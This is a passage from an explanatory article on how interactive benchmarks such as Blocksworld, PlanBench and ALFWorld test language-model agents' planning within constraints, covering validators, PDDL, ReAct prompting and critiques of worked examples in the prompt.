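# How interactive benchmarks test whether language-model agents can plan within constraints

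## What it means to plan within constraints, and how a test can check it

An interactive planning benchmark tests whether a language model can reach a goal in a simulated world without breaking that world's rules or exceeding the user's limits. The world may be a grid of rooms, a kitchen, a booking system or a puzzle in formal notation. The model acts as an agent by choosing actions, which the software around it (the harness) carries out in the simulation. A checker then tests whether the goal has been met at the end. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such benchmarks, counts a task as planning when the solver must keep track of states, reason about the effects of actions, pursue a goal and build a sequence of actions within constraints.

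The usual evidence that an agent can plan in such a world is its success rate, which doesn't show how the agent succeeded or why it failed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that an agent can reach the goal after taking an illegal step. It can also fail because of a single mistake, without ever coming near the goal, or because the goal was unreachable from the start. A test's validity is the degree to which its score reflects the ability it was designed to measure. Judging the validity of a planning test therefore requires an exact definition of a plan.

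### A task with three blocks

Blocksworld is a problem from planning research that later became a standard benchmark for language models. It has a table, blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. In one example with three blocks, block C starts on block A, and block B is by itself on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment. Here the starting state is: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, C is clear, B is clear, the hand is empty. ("Clear" means that nothing sits on the block and the hand is not holding it.) The hand has four actions. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from another block. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it changes. Valmeekam, Olmo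 and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, follow the usual practice of splitting effects into facts that an action adds and facts that it deletes, so that

new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts.

A planning task, then, consists of a starting state s₀, a set of actions, a set of goal states G, and a transition function γ. Given a state and an action, γ returns the next state if the preconditions hold and is undefined if they do not. A sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T is executable if γ is defined at every step, and it is a valid plan if, in addition, the last state belongs to G. (A valid plan and a valid test are separate notions that happen to share a word.)

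This plan is valid:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan would work, because C has to come off A, B has to go onto C, and A has to go onto B. Each of those moves takes one action to lift the block and another to release it.

A model might instead start with the other half of the goal by putting A on B. The table shows each step of its plan.

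| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Yes | The hand holds C; A becomes clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Yes | C is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | Yes | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Yes | A is on B; B is no longer clear |
| 5 | Pick up B | No: B is not clear | Rejected |
| 6 | Stack B on C | Not reached | |

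A program that does this bookkeeping is called a validator. Planning researchers commonly use VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004) and first developed to check several thousand plans from a competition between planning programs. VAL simulates the plan from the starting state, checking each action's preconditions before applying its effects, then compares the final state with the goal. In its simplest mode, it reports only that a plan has failed, which is often useless. For example, a factory machine may have a long list of conditions for starting, and the plan may fail only because no earlier step switched the machine on. Howey and colleagues therefore added advice that names the missing condition but mostly leaves the remedy to a human planner. A sample verdict in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) is similar. It rejects a Blocksworld plan at step 8, which stacks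 A on B, because B is not clear.

A plan can also fail without an illegal step. If the model had stopped after step 4 above, every action would have been legal, but B would still not be on C. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish these failures from illegal steps, which requires checking more than the final state.

### The same task in formal notation

To run such checks automatically, a validator needs the rules in a form that leaves nothing to interpretation. The standard form is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. This is the action of picking up a block, with the same conditions and effects as in the domain that *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prints in full:

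```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b))))
```

In plain words, the hand may pick up any block b if the hand is empty, b is on the table and nothing is on top of b. Afterwards the hand holds b and is no longer empty, and b is no longer on the table or counted as clear. Step 5 of the failed plan meets the first two conditions but violates the third, because A is on top of B.

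Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file defines what all tasks of a kind share: the types of object, the possible facts about them and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner, a search program with no language model, reads both files and looks for a plan. Good classical planners are guaranteed to return only valid plans (soundness) and, given enough time and memory, to find a plan whenever one exists (completeness). Language models offer neither guarantee, so Corrêa and colleagues check every plan a model writes with VAL before counting it.

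The model need not see any PDDL. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe each task to the model in ordinary prose and keep the formal version hidden, using it to check the model's responses. A classical planner performs the same whether an action is called "pick-up" or a string of random letters, but a language model may rely on the meaning of the words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) therefore distinguish a task's structural difficulty, which they measure by the length of its shortest plan, from the difficulty of interpreting its vocabulary.

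A valid plan need not be the shortest one. In the example above, a model that put A on B too early could still take A off, set it on the table, and then stack B on C and A on B. The whole plan would take ten actions instead of six, but it would be valid. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, which planning researchers call satisficing. Optimal planning requires a shortest or lowest-cost plan and is much harder in general. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report both success and a score that divides the shortest possible length by the plan's length, so the ten-action plan would score 0.6. Some tasks, such as putting A on B and B on A at once, have no valid plan, and the correct answer is to say so.

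The length of a plan depends on what counts as one action. Debnath and colleagues illustrate their definition with three blocks on a table and say that the shortest plan for putting one block on another is a single action. That is right only if one action both lifts and places the block. With the four actions used here, the shortest plan takes two actions.

### Limits from the world, from the user and on shared resources

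In Blocksworld, every constraint is a precondition, and the simulator enforces it by refusing any action that violates it. Everyday tasks add other kinds of constraints. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of getting the wrinkles out of a suit. If there is no iron at home, that is a world constraint, which the environment sets, and a plan that calls for an iron cannot go ahead. If the suit's owner worries about tools that produce high heat, that is a user constraint, and using an iron would be a failure even if a working one were available.

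A simulator that models only the household will carry out the ironing, so the checker needs a separate record of what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues list both sorts of constraint for every task and have language models judge which ones a proposed plan violates. Designers who use PDDL can write the user's wish as an extra precondition or, since the 2006 version, as a condition on the whole course of the plan.

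Limits on a shared resource are also difficult because a plan can break them even when no single step does. Suppose a traveller has 300 euros for a weekend. A train ticket at 120, a hotel room at 150 and a concert at 60 are each within the budget, but together they cost 330. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast global limits like this one, on money or time, with local constraints, which a planner can satisfy one choice at a time. How many steps a limit covers is independent of who sets it. The budget is a user constraint because the traveller set it, while the number of hours in the weekend comes from the world. A formal model tracks a shared resource as a number in the state. In one of the domains that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use, for example, a server can take on more work only while its current load is below its capacity.

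### Planning on paper and planning while acting

The six-step plan is open-loop because a model can write it out in full before the hand moves. A closed-loop agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by how they use observations. An open-loop system acts only on its first observation.

In the three-block example, the planner can calculate anything it would learn by looking again, because the description lists every fact and each action has exactly one outcome. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) pairs this kind of full sight with open-loop planning, and partial sight with closed-loop planning. Sight is normally partial in BabyAI, for example, a grid of rooms where the agent sees only nearby squares and may have to open a door to learn what is behind it. *Using Language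 Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) lists three further reasons for physical robots to keep looking: the plan may be wrong from the start, a correct plan may go wrong in execution, and the surroundings may change unpredictably.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, acting is no harder than planning on paper, even though more can go wrong. An agent can spend its first few calls reading the task, work out a complete plan internally, and then execute it without using any further observations, so it can solve anything an open-loop planner can. The proof requires actions with fixed outcomes, a description that the agent can retrieve in full, and a step limit that leaves room for both reading and acting. If an agent does worse under those conditions than the same model does on paper, the shortfall comes from the agent rather than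 the environment. The argument does not hold when the agent can observe only part of the environment.

Closed-loop tests also differ in how they handle invalid actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the episode at the first action whose preconditions do not hold because, they argue, such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in real use. They also separate actions that inspect the world from actions that change it, so that they can count how often an agent checks before making a change. A harness can instead return an error message and let the agent try something else. An invalid action then also gives the agent information, so the two designs can produce quite different results for the same model.

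### Why a fluent plan can fail

Both open-loop and closed-loop planners depend on grounding, the match between what the model states or assumes and the actual objects, states and rules of the environment. Language models write fluent instructions that leave out steps. A human cook who reads "chop the lettuce" will take the lettuce from the fridge, find a knife and free a hand without being told. The simulated kitchen in *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does not fill in missing steps. The agent can grab an object only if its hands are empty, and it can chop only if it is holding the knife. A plan that skips a required step may read like a good recipe and still fail at the first unmet precondition.

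The simulated kitchen also tracks facts that are not part of any action's preconditions. If an agent slices raw chicken on a board and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds, so an agent that replans only after an error message will not replan. The simulation transfers the contamination from the chicken to the board to the vegetables, and an audit of the final state detects it after the last step. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure, in contrast to an immediate failure, which blocks the action in progress. They also classify it as irreversible, because no later step can undo the transfer.

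Validators have the same limitation. They check a plan against a formal model of the world, so the score can't reflect anything that model leaves out. If the formal model of the kitchen had no fact for contamination, a validator would accept the chicken-and-salad plan.

### Four causes of failure, and two rival explanations of success

A validator finds the step where a plan fails but doesn't explain the error. In the earlier example, it rejected the plan at step 5, which called for lifting B from under A.

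One possible cause is that the agent misreads the state. A closed-loop agent might look at the table after step 4 and wrongly conclude that A is beside B. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which sorts agents' failures by origin, gives an example from the web. After a slow page load and a pop-up banner, an agent continues as though it had reached one person's profile while the screen still shows another's.

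The agent may instead have mispredicted the effect of an action. For example, it may have the positions right but not work out that stacking A on B makes B unavailable. This kind of error is not always clearly distinct from misreading. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose command fails for lack of permission, but which keeps issuing commands that depend on the change it expected. They class this as a failure to detect what the environment did, but it could equally be called a wrong prediction that the agent never checked.

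An agent can also search badly without breaking any rules. Putting A on B first satisfies half the goal immediately, so it looks like progress, but the agent will have to undo it. An agent that understands the rules perfectly could still make this choice and then take the ten-step detour or stall. Search errors often consist of legal steps taken in the wrong order. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data.

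Finally, the agent may have lost track of a constraint. The prompt stated that only clear blocks can move, but by step 5 the rule no longer affects the agent's choice. The agent may still be able to repeat the rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, study models that can repeat an instruction on request but no longer obey it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for a related fault, in which the agent acts on an outdated fact or limit even though the current one is in its context. Better retrieval does not fix state drift, because the agent already has the current information.

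These causes can occur together, and Wang and colleagues let one failed run carry several labels. The labels can help in choosing a remedy. If a bad plan stems from a forgotten limit, for example, an explicit list of constraints may help more than further training on plans. Outside formal puzzles, an agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that in web and household simulations the cause may be poor perception, a brittle interface or missing knowledge.

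High scores can also have explanations other than planning ability. The model may have seen the task, or one much like it, in its training text or in a worked example (a solved task placed in the prompt), and may reproduce the solution without working it out. The environment may also let an agent reach the goal without planning, for example by allowing unlimited retries or checking only the final state.

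## Household and grid worlds, and the influence of worked examples in the prompt (2018 to 2024)

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built several simulated worlds for agents that learn by training, often over many thousands of episodes. Researchers later tested language models in the same worlds with only a prompt and no practice, so they had to decide how much the prompt should explain. For several years, they usually included one or two worked examples. By 2024, researchers were disputing how much of the models' scores came from these examples.

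### Three worlds built for trained agents

BabyAI, which Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues released in 2018, is a grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and coloured doors. The agent gets an instruction in a small artificial subset of English, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and toggle whatever is in front of it. Toggling opens a door, but a locked door needs a key of the same colour. The only feedback is the agent's next view, a seven-by-seven patch of squares that is blocked by walls and closed doors. Walking into a wall changes nothing. The agent succeeds if it fulfils the instruction before the step limit. The 19 levels range from finding a ball in a single room to following chains of commands across a maze of nine rooms. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how many demonstrations an agent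 needs to learn the language, and found that even fairly simple levels required hundreds of thousands.

Testing a language model in BabyAI requires a harness that describes the grid in words. *BALROG*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, describes a suite of games that includes five BabyAI tasks. Each model gets a description of the valid actions and plays every task between 5 and 25 times. LLM-BabyBench later used the same rooms to test prediction and planning separately.

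VirtualHome, by Xavier Puig and colleagues (2018), simulates whole flats. Crowd workers described everyday activities such as making coffee, then wrote each one as a program whose steps pair an action with an object, such as "walk to the kitchen", "find the cup" and "grab the cup". The simulator tracks the state and position of each object, and its actions have preconditions. To grab a cup, the agent must be near it and have a free hand. A program stops at the first step whose preconditions aren't met. Puig and colleagues compared each generated program with one that a person had written for the same activity, and checked separately whether it would run. VirtualHome had no general test for whether an activity had achieved its purpose.

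Mohit Shridhar and colleagues published ALFWorld in 2021 as a text version of ALFRED, their earlier set of household tasks in a visual simulator. Each episode starts with a list of the furniture in a room and one of six types of goal: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The agent types short commands (go to, open, close, take, put, clean, heat, cool, use) and reads a sentence or two in reply. It can carry only one object at a time, and it has to go to a cupboard and open it to find out what is inside.

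ALFWorld gives the agent little feedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TALES*, a collection of text games for testing language models, that the only error message is "Nothing happens", whether the agent has misspelt a command or tried something impossible. Under the standard rule, as described in *T²PO* (2026), a paper on training agents, success depends only on whether the final state satisfies every goal condition. The same paper counts 3,827 task instances. Most are for training, and 134, set in rooms that the training tasks do not use, became the usual test.

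In the 12 ALFWorld games that Cui and colleagues use, the reference solution averages about six commands, and no action can make the goal unreachable. An agent therefore needs little of the search that makes Blocksworld hard, and mostly has to find the object and know which commands exist. The environment can also fail to register a completed task, as happened in two of the 14 tasks that Dutta and Hsiao (2024) ran in *Towards Autonomous Agents*.

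### Sensible plans that a simulator could not run

The first well-known attempt to use a general language model as a household planner was open-loop. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Wenlong Huang and colleagues (2022) showed models one worked example from VirtualHome and asked them to plan other activities. Human judges rated about 78% of the largest GPT-3 model's plans as correct, but the simulator could run only about 8%. Plans failed when they used actions or objects that VirtualHome did not have, or left out steps such as walking to the fridge before opening it. The same judges rated only about 70% of the human-written programs as correct, so a high rating showed little more than that a plan sounded right.

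Huang and colleagues then changed the procedure without changing the model. They chose the worked example for its similarity to the new activity. After the model wrote a step, a second program replaced it with the most similar permitted action and added that action to the prompt, so that the next step would follow from it. This substitution can make a plan executable but wrong. The share of GPT-3's plans that could be executed rose to about 73%, but the share that judges called correct fell to about 66%.

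Michael Ahn and colleagues (2022) faced the same gap with a physical robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the paper that introduced SayCan. Their robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to a table. For each skill, a value function learned from practice estimated the chance of success from the robot's current position. The language model supplied the other half of the decision, the probability of that skill's description as the next line of a plan. SayCan multiplied the two:

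score(skill) = P(description of skill | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, then repeated the calculation. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "go to the counter" 0.3. If no sponge is within reach, the value function might give the first skill 0.1 and the second 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. Once it is there, picking up the sponge scores higher.

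On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan with Google's PaLM model chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time. Without the value functions, which ground its choices in what the robot can currently do, it chose a suitable sequence 67% of the time. SayCan's formula scores only the next skill, so it cannot detect a step that is possible now but blocks a later one. It also has no term for what the user would rather avoid.

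### ReAct

SayCan restricted what the model could propose. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published later in 2022, let the model propose anything and then showed it the result. It is a closed-loop method with three kinds of text:

1. A thought is a line that begins with "think:". The harness sends it to the simulator like any other line, but replaces the simulator's reply with "OK."
2. An action is a command to the simulator.
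3. An observation is the simulator's reply.

The harness adds each line to the prompt and calls the model again, for up to 50 steps in ALFWorld.

In one of ReAct's worked examples, the agent must put a spray bottle on a toilet. Its first thought restates the goal. In its next thought, it lists likely places for a spray bottle, including four cabinets, the countertop and the sink, and decides to check them in order. The agent goes to cabinet 1 and sees a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. It then finds the spray bottle in cabinet 2 and thinks that it should now take it. A thought doesn't change the state of the world, and it can affect the outcome only because the model reads it before choosing the next action.

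The ALFWorld prompt consisted of one line of instruction, two worked examples and the new task, with no list of commands. ALFWorld has six task types, and the harness always chose two examples of the same type as the new task, but with different objects and rooms. The agent therefore never had to work out what type of task it was facing.

Dutta and Hsiao report that ReAct scored 70.9% on the 134 test tasks with PaLM-540B and 78.4% with text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. Neither model is still available. These results were striking in 2022 because the best trained agent in Yao and colleagues' comparison reached 37%. PaLM scored 45% with a baseline called Act, which used the same examples with the thoughts removed. Many readers concluded that writing out thoughts between actions had made the model a better planner. But 70.9% was the best score from six prompts that differed only in their two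 examples and the order of those examples, and the worst prompt scored 48%.

### What changed the score in 2024

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested which part of the prompt accounted for ReAct's performance. They changed only the worked examples, keeping the tasks and the simulator the same. Their variations moved the thoughts within the examples, changed the thoughts' content, or made the examples less similar to the task.

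They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 tasks, ten of each type. The table gives the models' success rates as percentages.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| **Placement of thoughts** | | | | |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
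| Moved to the start, without object or place names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| **Content of thoughts** | | | | |
| Replaced by an empty phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Two failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions added and explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| **Similarity to the task** | | | | |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
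| Different goal location, pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of the six types | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of the two examples from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

In the first row, which uses ReAct's own prompt, all four models scored well below PaLM-540B's 70.9%, even though they were newer.

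Putting all the thoughts in one block before the first action raised the success rates of the three OpenAI models by 17 to 20 percentage points, which goes against ReAct's claim that interleaving thoughts with actions improves performance. Claude's success rate fell by about 7 points, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 60 and could easily be chance.

The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is less one-sided than Verma and colleagues suggest. They replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". GPT-4 gained 13 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 2 and GPT-3.5 Instruct lost about 4. They conclude that the content hardly matters. However, Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 solved tasks to 18, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Claude had scored highest with the original prompt, so content did make a difference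 for the model that did best with ReAct.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer journal version, adds the Act baseline, which removes the thoughts from the examples. Removing them raised the score of a slightly later version of GPT-4 from 26.7% to 70.0% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.6% to 34.3%. It lowered Claude's score from 56.6% to 43.3% and GPT-3.5 Instruct's from 50.7% to 44% (the journal version puts GPT-3.5 Instruct's ReAct score six points higher than the preprint does). In 2024, thoughts between actions therefore helped some models and badly hurt another. Even straight after a thought, 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's actions and about 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were invalid.

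The journal version also covers WebShop, a simulated online shop, where no model scored above 8% with any prompt. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this low, so the WebShop results add little evidence.

Some of the ALFWorld differences are also small relative to the sampling error. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. Bhambri and colleagues report margins of about 10 points, which would be right for 100 tasks. In the last row of the table, where both examples came from another task type, every model fell below 7%, and that result holds whichever margin is used.

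### Was it similarity?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the example in the prompt, without any general reasoning. The last row seems to support this strongly, since the six task types share a simulator, rules and up to 80% of their actions.

But the mismatched examples left out necessary commands as well as a similar solution. ReAct's prompt had no list of commands, so the model could learn them only from the examples. For a task of putting an object somewhere, Verma and colleagues substituted examples of examining an object under a lamp, which don't require the command "put … in/on …". For cleaning tasks they substituted cooling, and for heating tasks plain placing. An agent could know that a dirty plate has to go to the sink and still never find the phrase that ALFWorld accepts, especially when every wrong guess brings the same "Nothing happens".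 On this reading, the collapse reflects missing information about the environment.

In one transcript from the journal version, an agent with two lamp examples in its prompt finds the pencil it needs, then goes from shelf to shelf reporting that it cannot find a place to put it. It ends by remarking that no household members are available to help. The agent seems to lack the right command, but an agent with matching examples failed the same task in much the same way, so the transcript is weak evidence that the choice of examples caused the failure.

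Two smaller experiments separate the explanations better because their examples showed every command the agent would need. In the first, GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and had to put two objects somewhere, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the second, it was given examples of heating an object and placing it but only had to place one, and its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. Missing vocabulary can't explain either result, and both support Verma and colleagues, although they cover only one model, which has a strong tendency to continue whatever pattern it is given.

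The synonym test is weaker than presented. Verma and colleagues made 36 substitutions in the examples, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet" and "oven" for "microwave", but kept the original words in the task itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped to 1.6%, and GPT-4 lost 10 points. GPT-3.5 Instruct gained 3 points and Claude lost about 7, both within the margin of error. Some of the substitutions also change the meaning: a vase becomes a flowerpot and a credit card becomes an "amexcard". The test can detect literal copying, because an agent that copies "oven" from an example into a kitchen that has only a "microwave" gets an error, but it detected this clearly only in GPT-3.5 Turbo and perhaps in GPT-4.

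This line of criticism is also open to the objection that learning from examples is a legitimate ability. A model could not pass ALFWorld by repeating an example word for word, because the objects, furniture and hiding places all differ. It had to recognise which parts of the example applied to the new task, search an unfamiliar room and stop searching at the right moment. The GPT-3 models of 2022 did this on more than three-quarters of the tasks.

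The objection is sound, but it narrows what the score means. A planner that knows the actions can combine them for a new goal, such as putting away two soap bottles after seeing an example with one. GPT-3.5 Instruct mostly could not. A ReAct score from that period is reasonable evidence that a model could follow a demonstration in a new room, but poor evidence that it could plan in ALFWorld. Verma and colleagues also stress a practical problem, which is that someone has to write an example for each type of task. This is manageable for six types, but a robot that takes arbitrary requests would need far more examples.

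### Current models without worked examples

Since 2025, models have done well in ALFWorld without any examples in the prompt. The prompt that Cui and colleagues used in April 2025 told the model only that it was playing a text game, that it should reply with one short phrase, and that it could try "help" if it got stuck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75.0% on their 12 ALFWorld games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, averaged 83.3%. Each game is worth about eight points, but both scores are still far above the 0% to 6.6% that models scored with mismatched examples a year earlier.

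The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) covers all 134 tasks. Its starting prompt also has no worked examples, and it counted a task as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.6%, GPT-5.4 76.9% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 53.0%. The models still received much of what a worked example used to supply, in a shorter form. The prompt gave the steps for each task type. For cleaning, these were to find the object, take it, clean it at the sink, go to the destination and put it down. The harness also listed the legal commands at every turn.

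The team then let another model revise the harness over several rounds, while the models playing the game stayed the same. The best scores were 94.8% for Sonnet 4.6, 97.8% for GPT-5.4 and 97.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. The gap between the strongest and weakest models shrank from 30 points to about 3. The revisions were tuned and scored on the same 134 tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Still, the original gap is hard to see as a measure of planning ability if edits to the surrounding software can nearly close it.

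Results by task type suggest what the models lack. The table shows success rates in per cent from three papers, in this order: *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026).

| Model | Place | Clean and place | Heat and place | Cool and place | All 134 tasks |
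|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B with ReAct | 96 | 55 | 57 | 38 | 61 |
| Gemma-4-26B with ReAct | 95.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.1 |
| GPT Luna | 87.5 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 55.2 |

Cleaning an object before placing it adds one stop and one command. A model that solves 23 of 24 plain placing tasks but none of the 75 that add this step probably fails because it does not know that the step exists or how to phrase the command, not because it lacks the ability to plan one more step. The Gemma result fits this explanation particularly well. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* proposes a method that raised the same model's success rate from 0% to 74.2% on cleaning and from 0% to 95.2% on cooling.

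Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, show the fault in a run with the goal "put a cool tomato in microwave". GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off, picked up a tomato and put it in the microwave without cooling it. It then typed "look" twenty times in a row and ran out of steps. In ALFWorld, "cool" in a goal means that the agent must use the command "cool tomato 1 with fridge 1", which is not obvious from ordinary English.

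Singh and colleagues had a coding agent study 50 earlier runs and write a page or two of rules about such conventions. With these rules in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on 50 new tasks rose from 56.7% to 78.7%, and Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 82.7% to 98.0%. GPT-5.4-mini skipped the cleaning, heating or cooling step in 11.5% of the tasks that required one, down from 35.9%. The rules were the same for every task, unlike the examples in ReAct, so the models could not have been copying a matching solution.

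The 2024 finding that agents fail without a closely matching example therefore no longer holds for capable models. But ALFWorld scores still depend heavily on how much the agent knows about ALFWorld, whether from examples, rules or training. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports 91.4% for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that had trained on ALFWorld tasks, against 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.0% for GPT-4o. Larger models may also be familiar with ALFWorld even when the prompt contains no examples, because ALFWorld and ReAct's examples have been public for years. Cui and colleagues think it likely that such games appeared in many leading models' training data.

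Output format also still distorts scores. GPT-4o scored 0% on every version of the prompt that Bhambri and colleagues tried, because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the simulator could not read. For much the same reason, *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which includes ALFWorld among its eight environments, counts badly formatted replies separately from invalid actions and from running out of turns. When a benchmark reports only a success rate, a model may have scored zero just because it added a sentence before each command.

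The doubts about thinking between actions also partly remain. In Singh and colleagues' tests, turning on the reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56.7% to 71.3% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 82.7% to 77.3%. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became less accurate as they were given more high-quality worked examples. One cause they identify is close textual similarity between the example and the problem, which had seemed indispensable in 2024.

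With careful harnesses, agents can now solve nearly all ALFWorld tasks. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7% on the 134 tasks and calls the benchmark saturated. ALFWorld could still settle the question that Verma and colleagues raised. Cui and colleagues and the Darwin Agent Team left out worked examples, and neither tried examples of the wrong type. Running a current model with two mismatched examples, once with a full list of commands and once without, would show how much of the 2024 collapse came from the missing commands.

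## Renaming the words of a puzzle to detect memorised plans (2022 to 2024)

In ALFWorld, an agent may fail only because it hasn't been told the right command. PlanBench, a benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, avoids this problem by stating all the rules of the puzzle in every prompt. In 2023 the group replaced the words in those rules without changing the rules themselves. GPT-4 had solved about a third of the tasks in their ordinary wording but solved almost none in the new wording. The group took this as evidence that language models retrieve familiar plans instead of working them out, although the drop has other possible explanations.

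### What PlanBench tests

Valmeekam and colleagues took PlanBench's tasks from two domains of the International Planning Competition, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks move packages within a city and aeroplanes move them between cities. The group has mostly used a set of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five coloured blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

A program generates each task at random in PDDL. A second program turns the task into English, using a fixed sentence pattern for each fact and action. If the prompt includes a worked example, a classical planner supplies its plan. The model must write one action per line. The software translates those lines back into PDDL and passes them to the validator VAL. If the software can't extract a plan from the response, the task counts as failed.

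PlanBench also tests several skills related to planning. The table shows how GPT-4 did on Blocksworld in 2023 with at least one worked example in every prompt.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan | 34.3 |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan with the lowest cost | 33 |
| Plan verification | Judge a plan and name a missing condition if it fails | 58.6 |
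| Plan execution | Give the state that results from a series of actions | 31.8 |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1 |
| Plan generalisation | Extend a repeating pattern to a new task | 28.2 |
| Plan reuse | Use only the first part of the plan in the example | 65.3 |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example's own task with the goal reworded | 58 to 87 |

In the goal reformulation tests, the plan in the prompt already solves the task, so the model only has to copy it. GPT-4 still failed 13% to 42% of the time, depending on how the goal had changed. It was also no better at predicting the result of a given series of actions than at writing a plan. That would be odd if GPT-4 planned by following the effects of each step, so it was an early reason to doubt that it did.

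People find these tasks fairly easy. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports a study in which 50 people each tried one Blocksworld task after reading the same rules as the models and seeing a worked example. Thirty-nine wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

### One rule in three wordings

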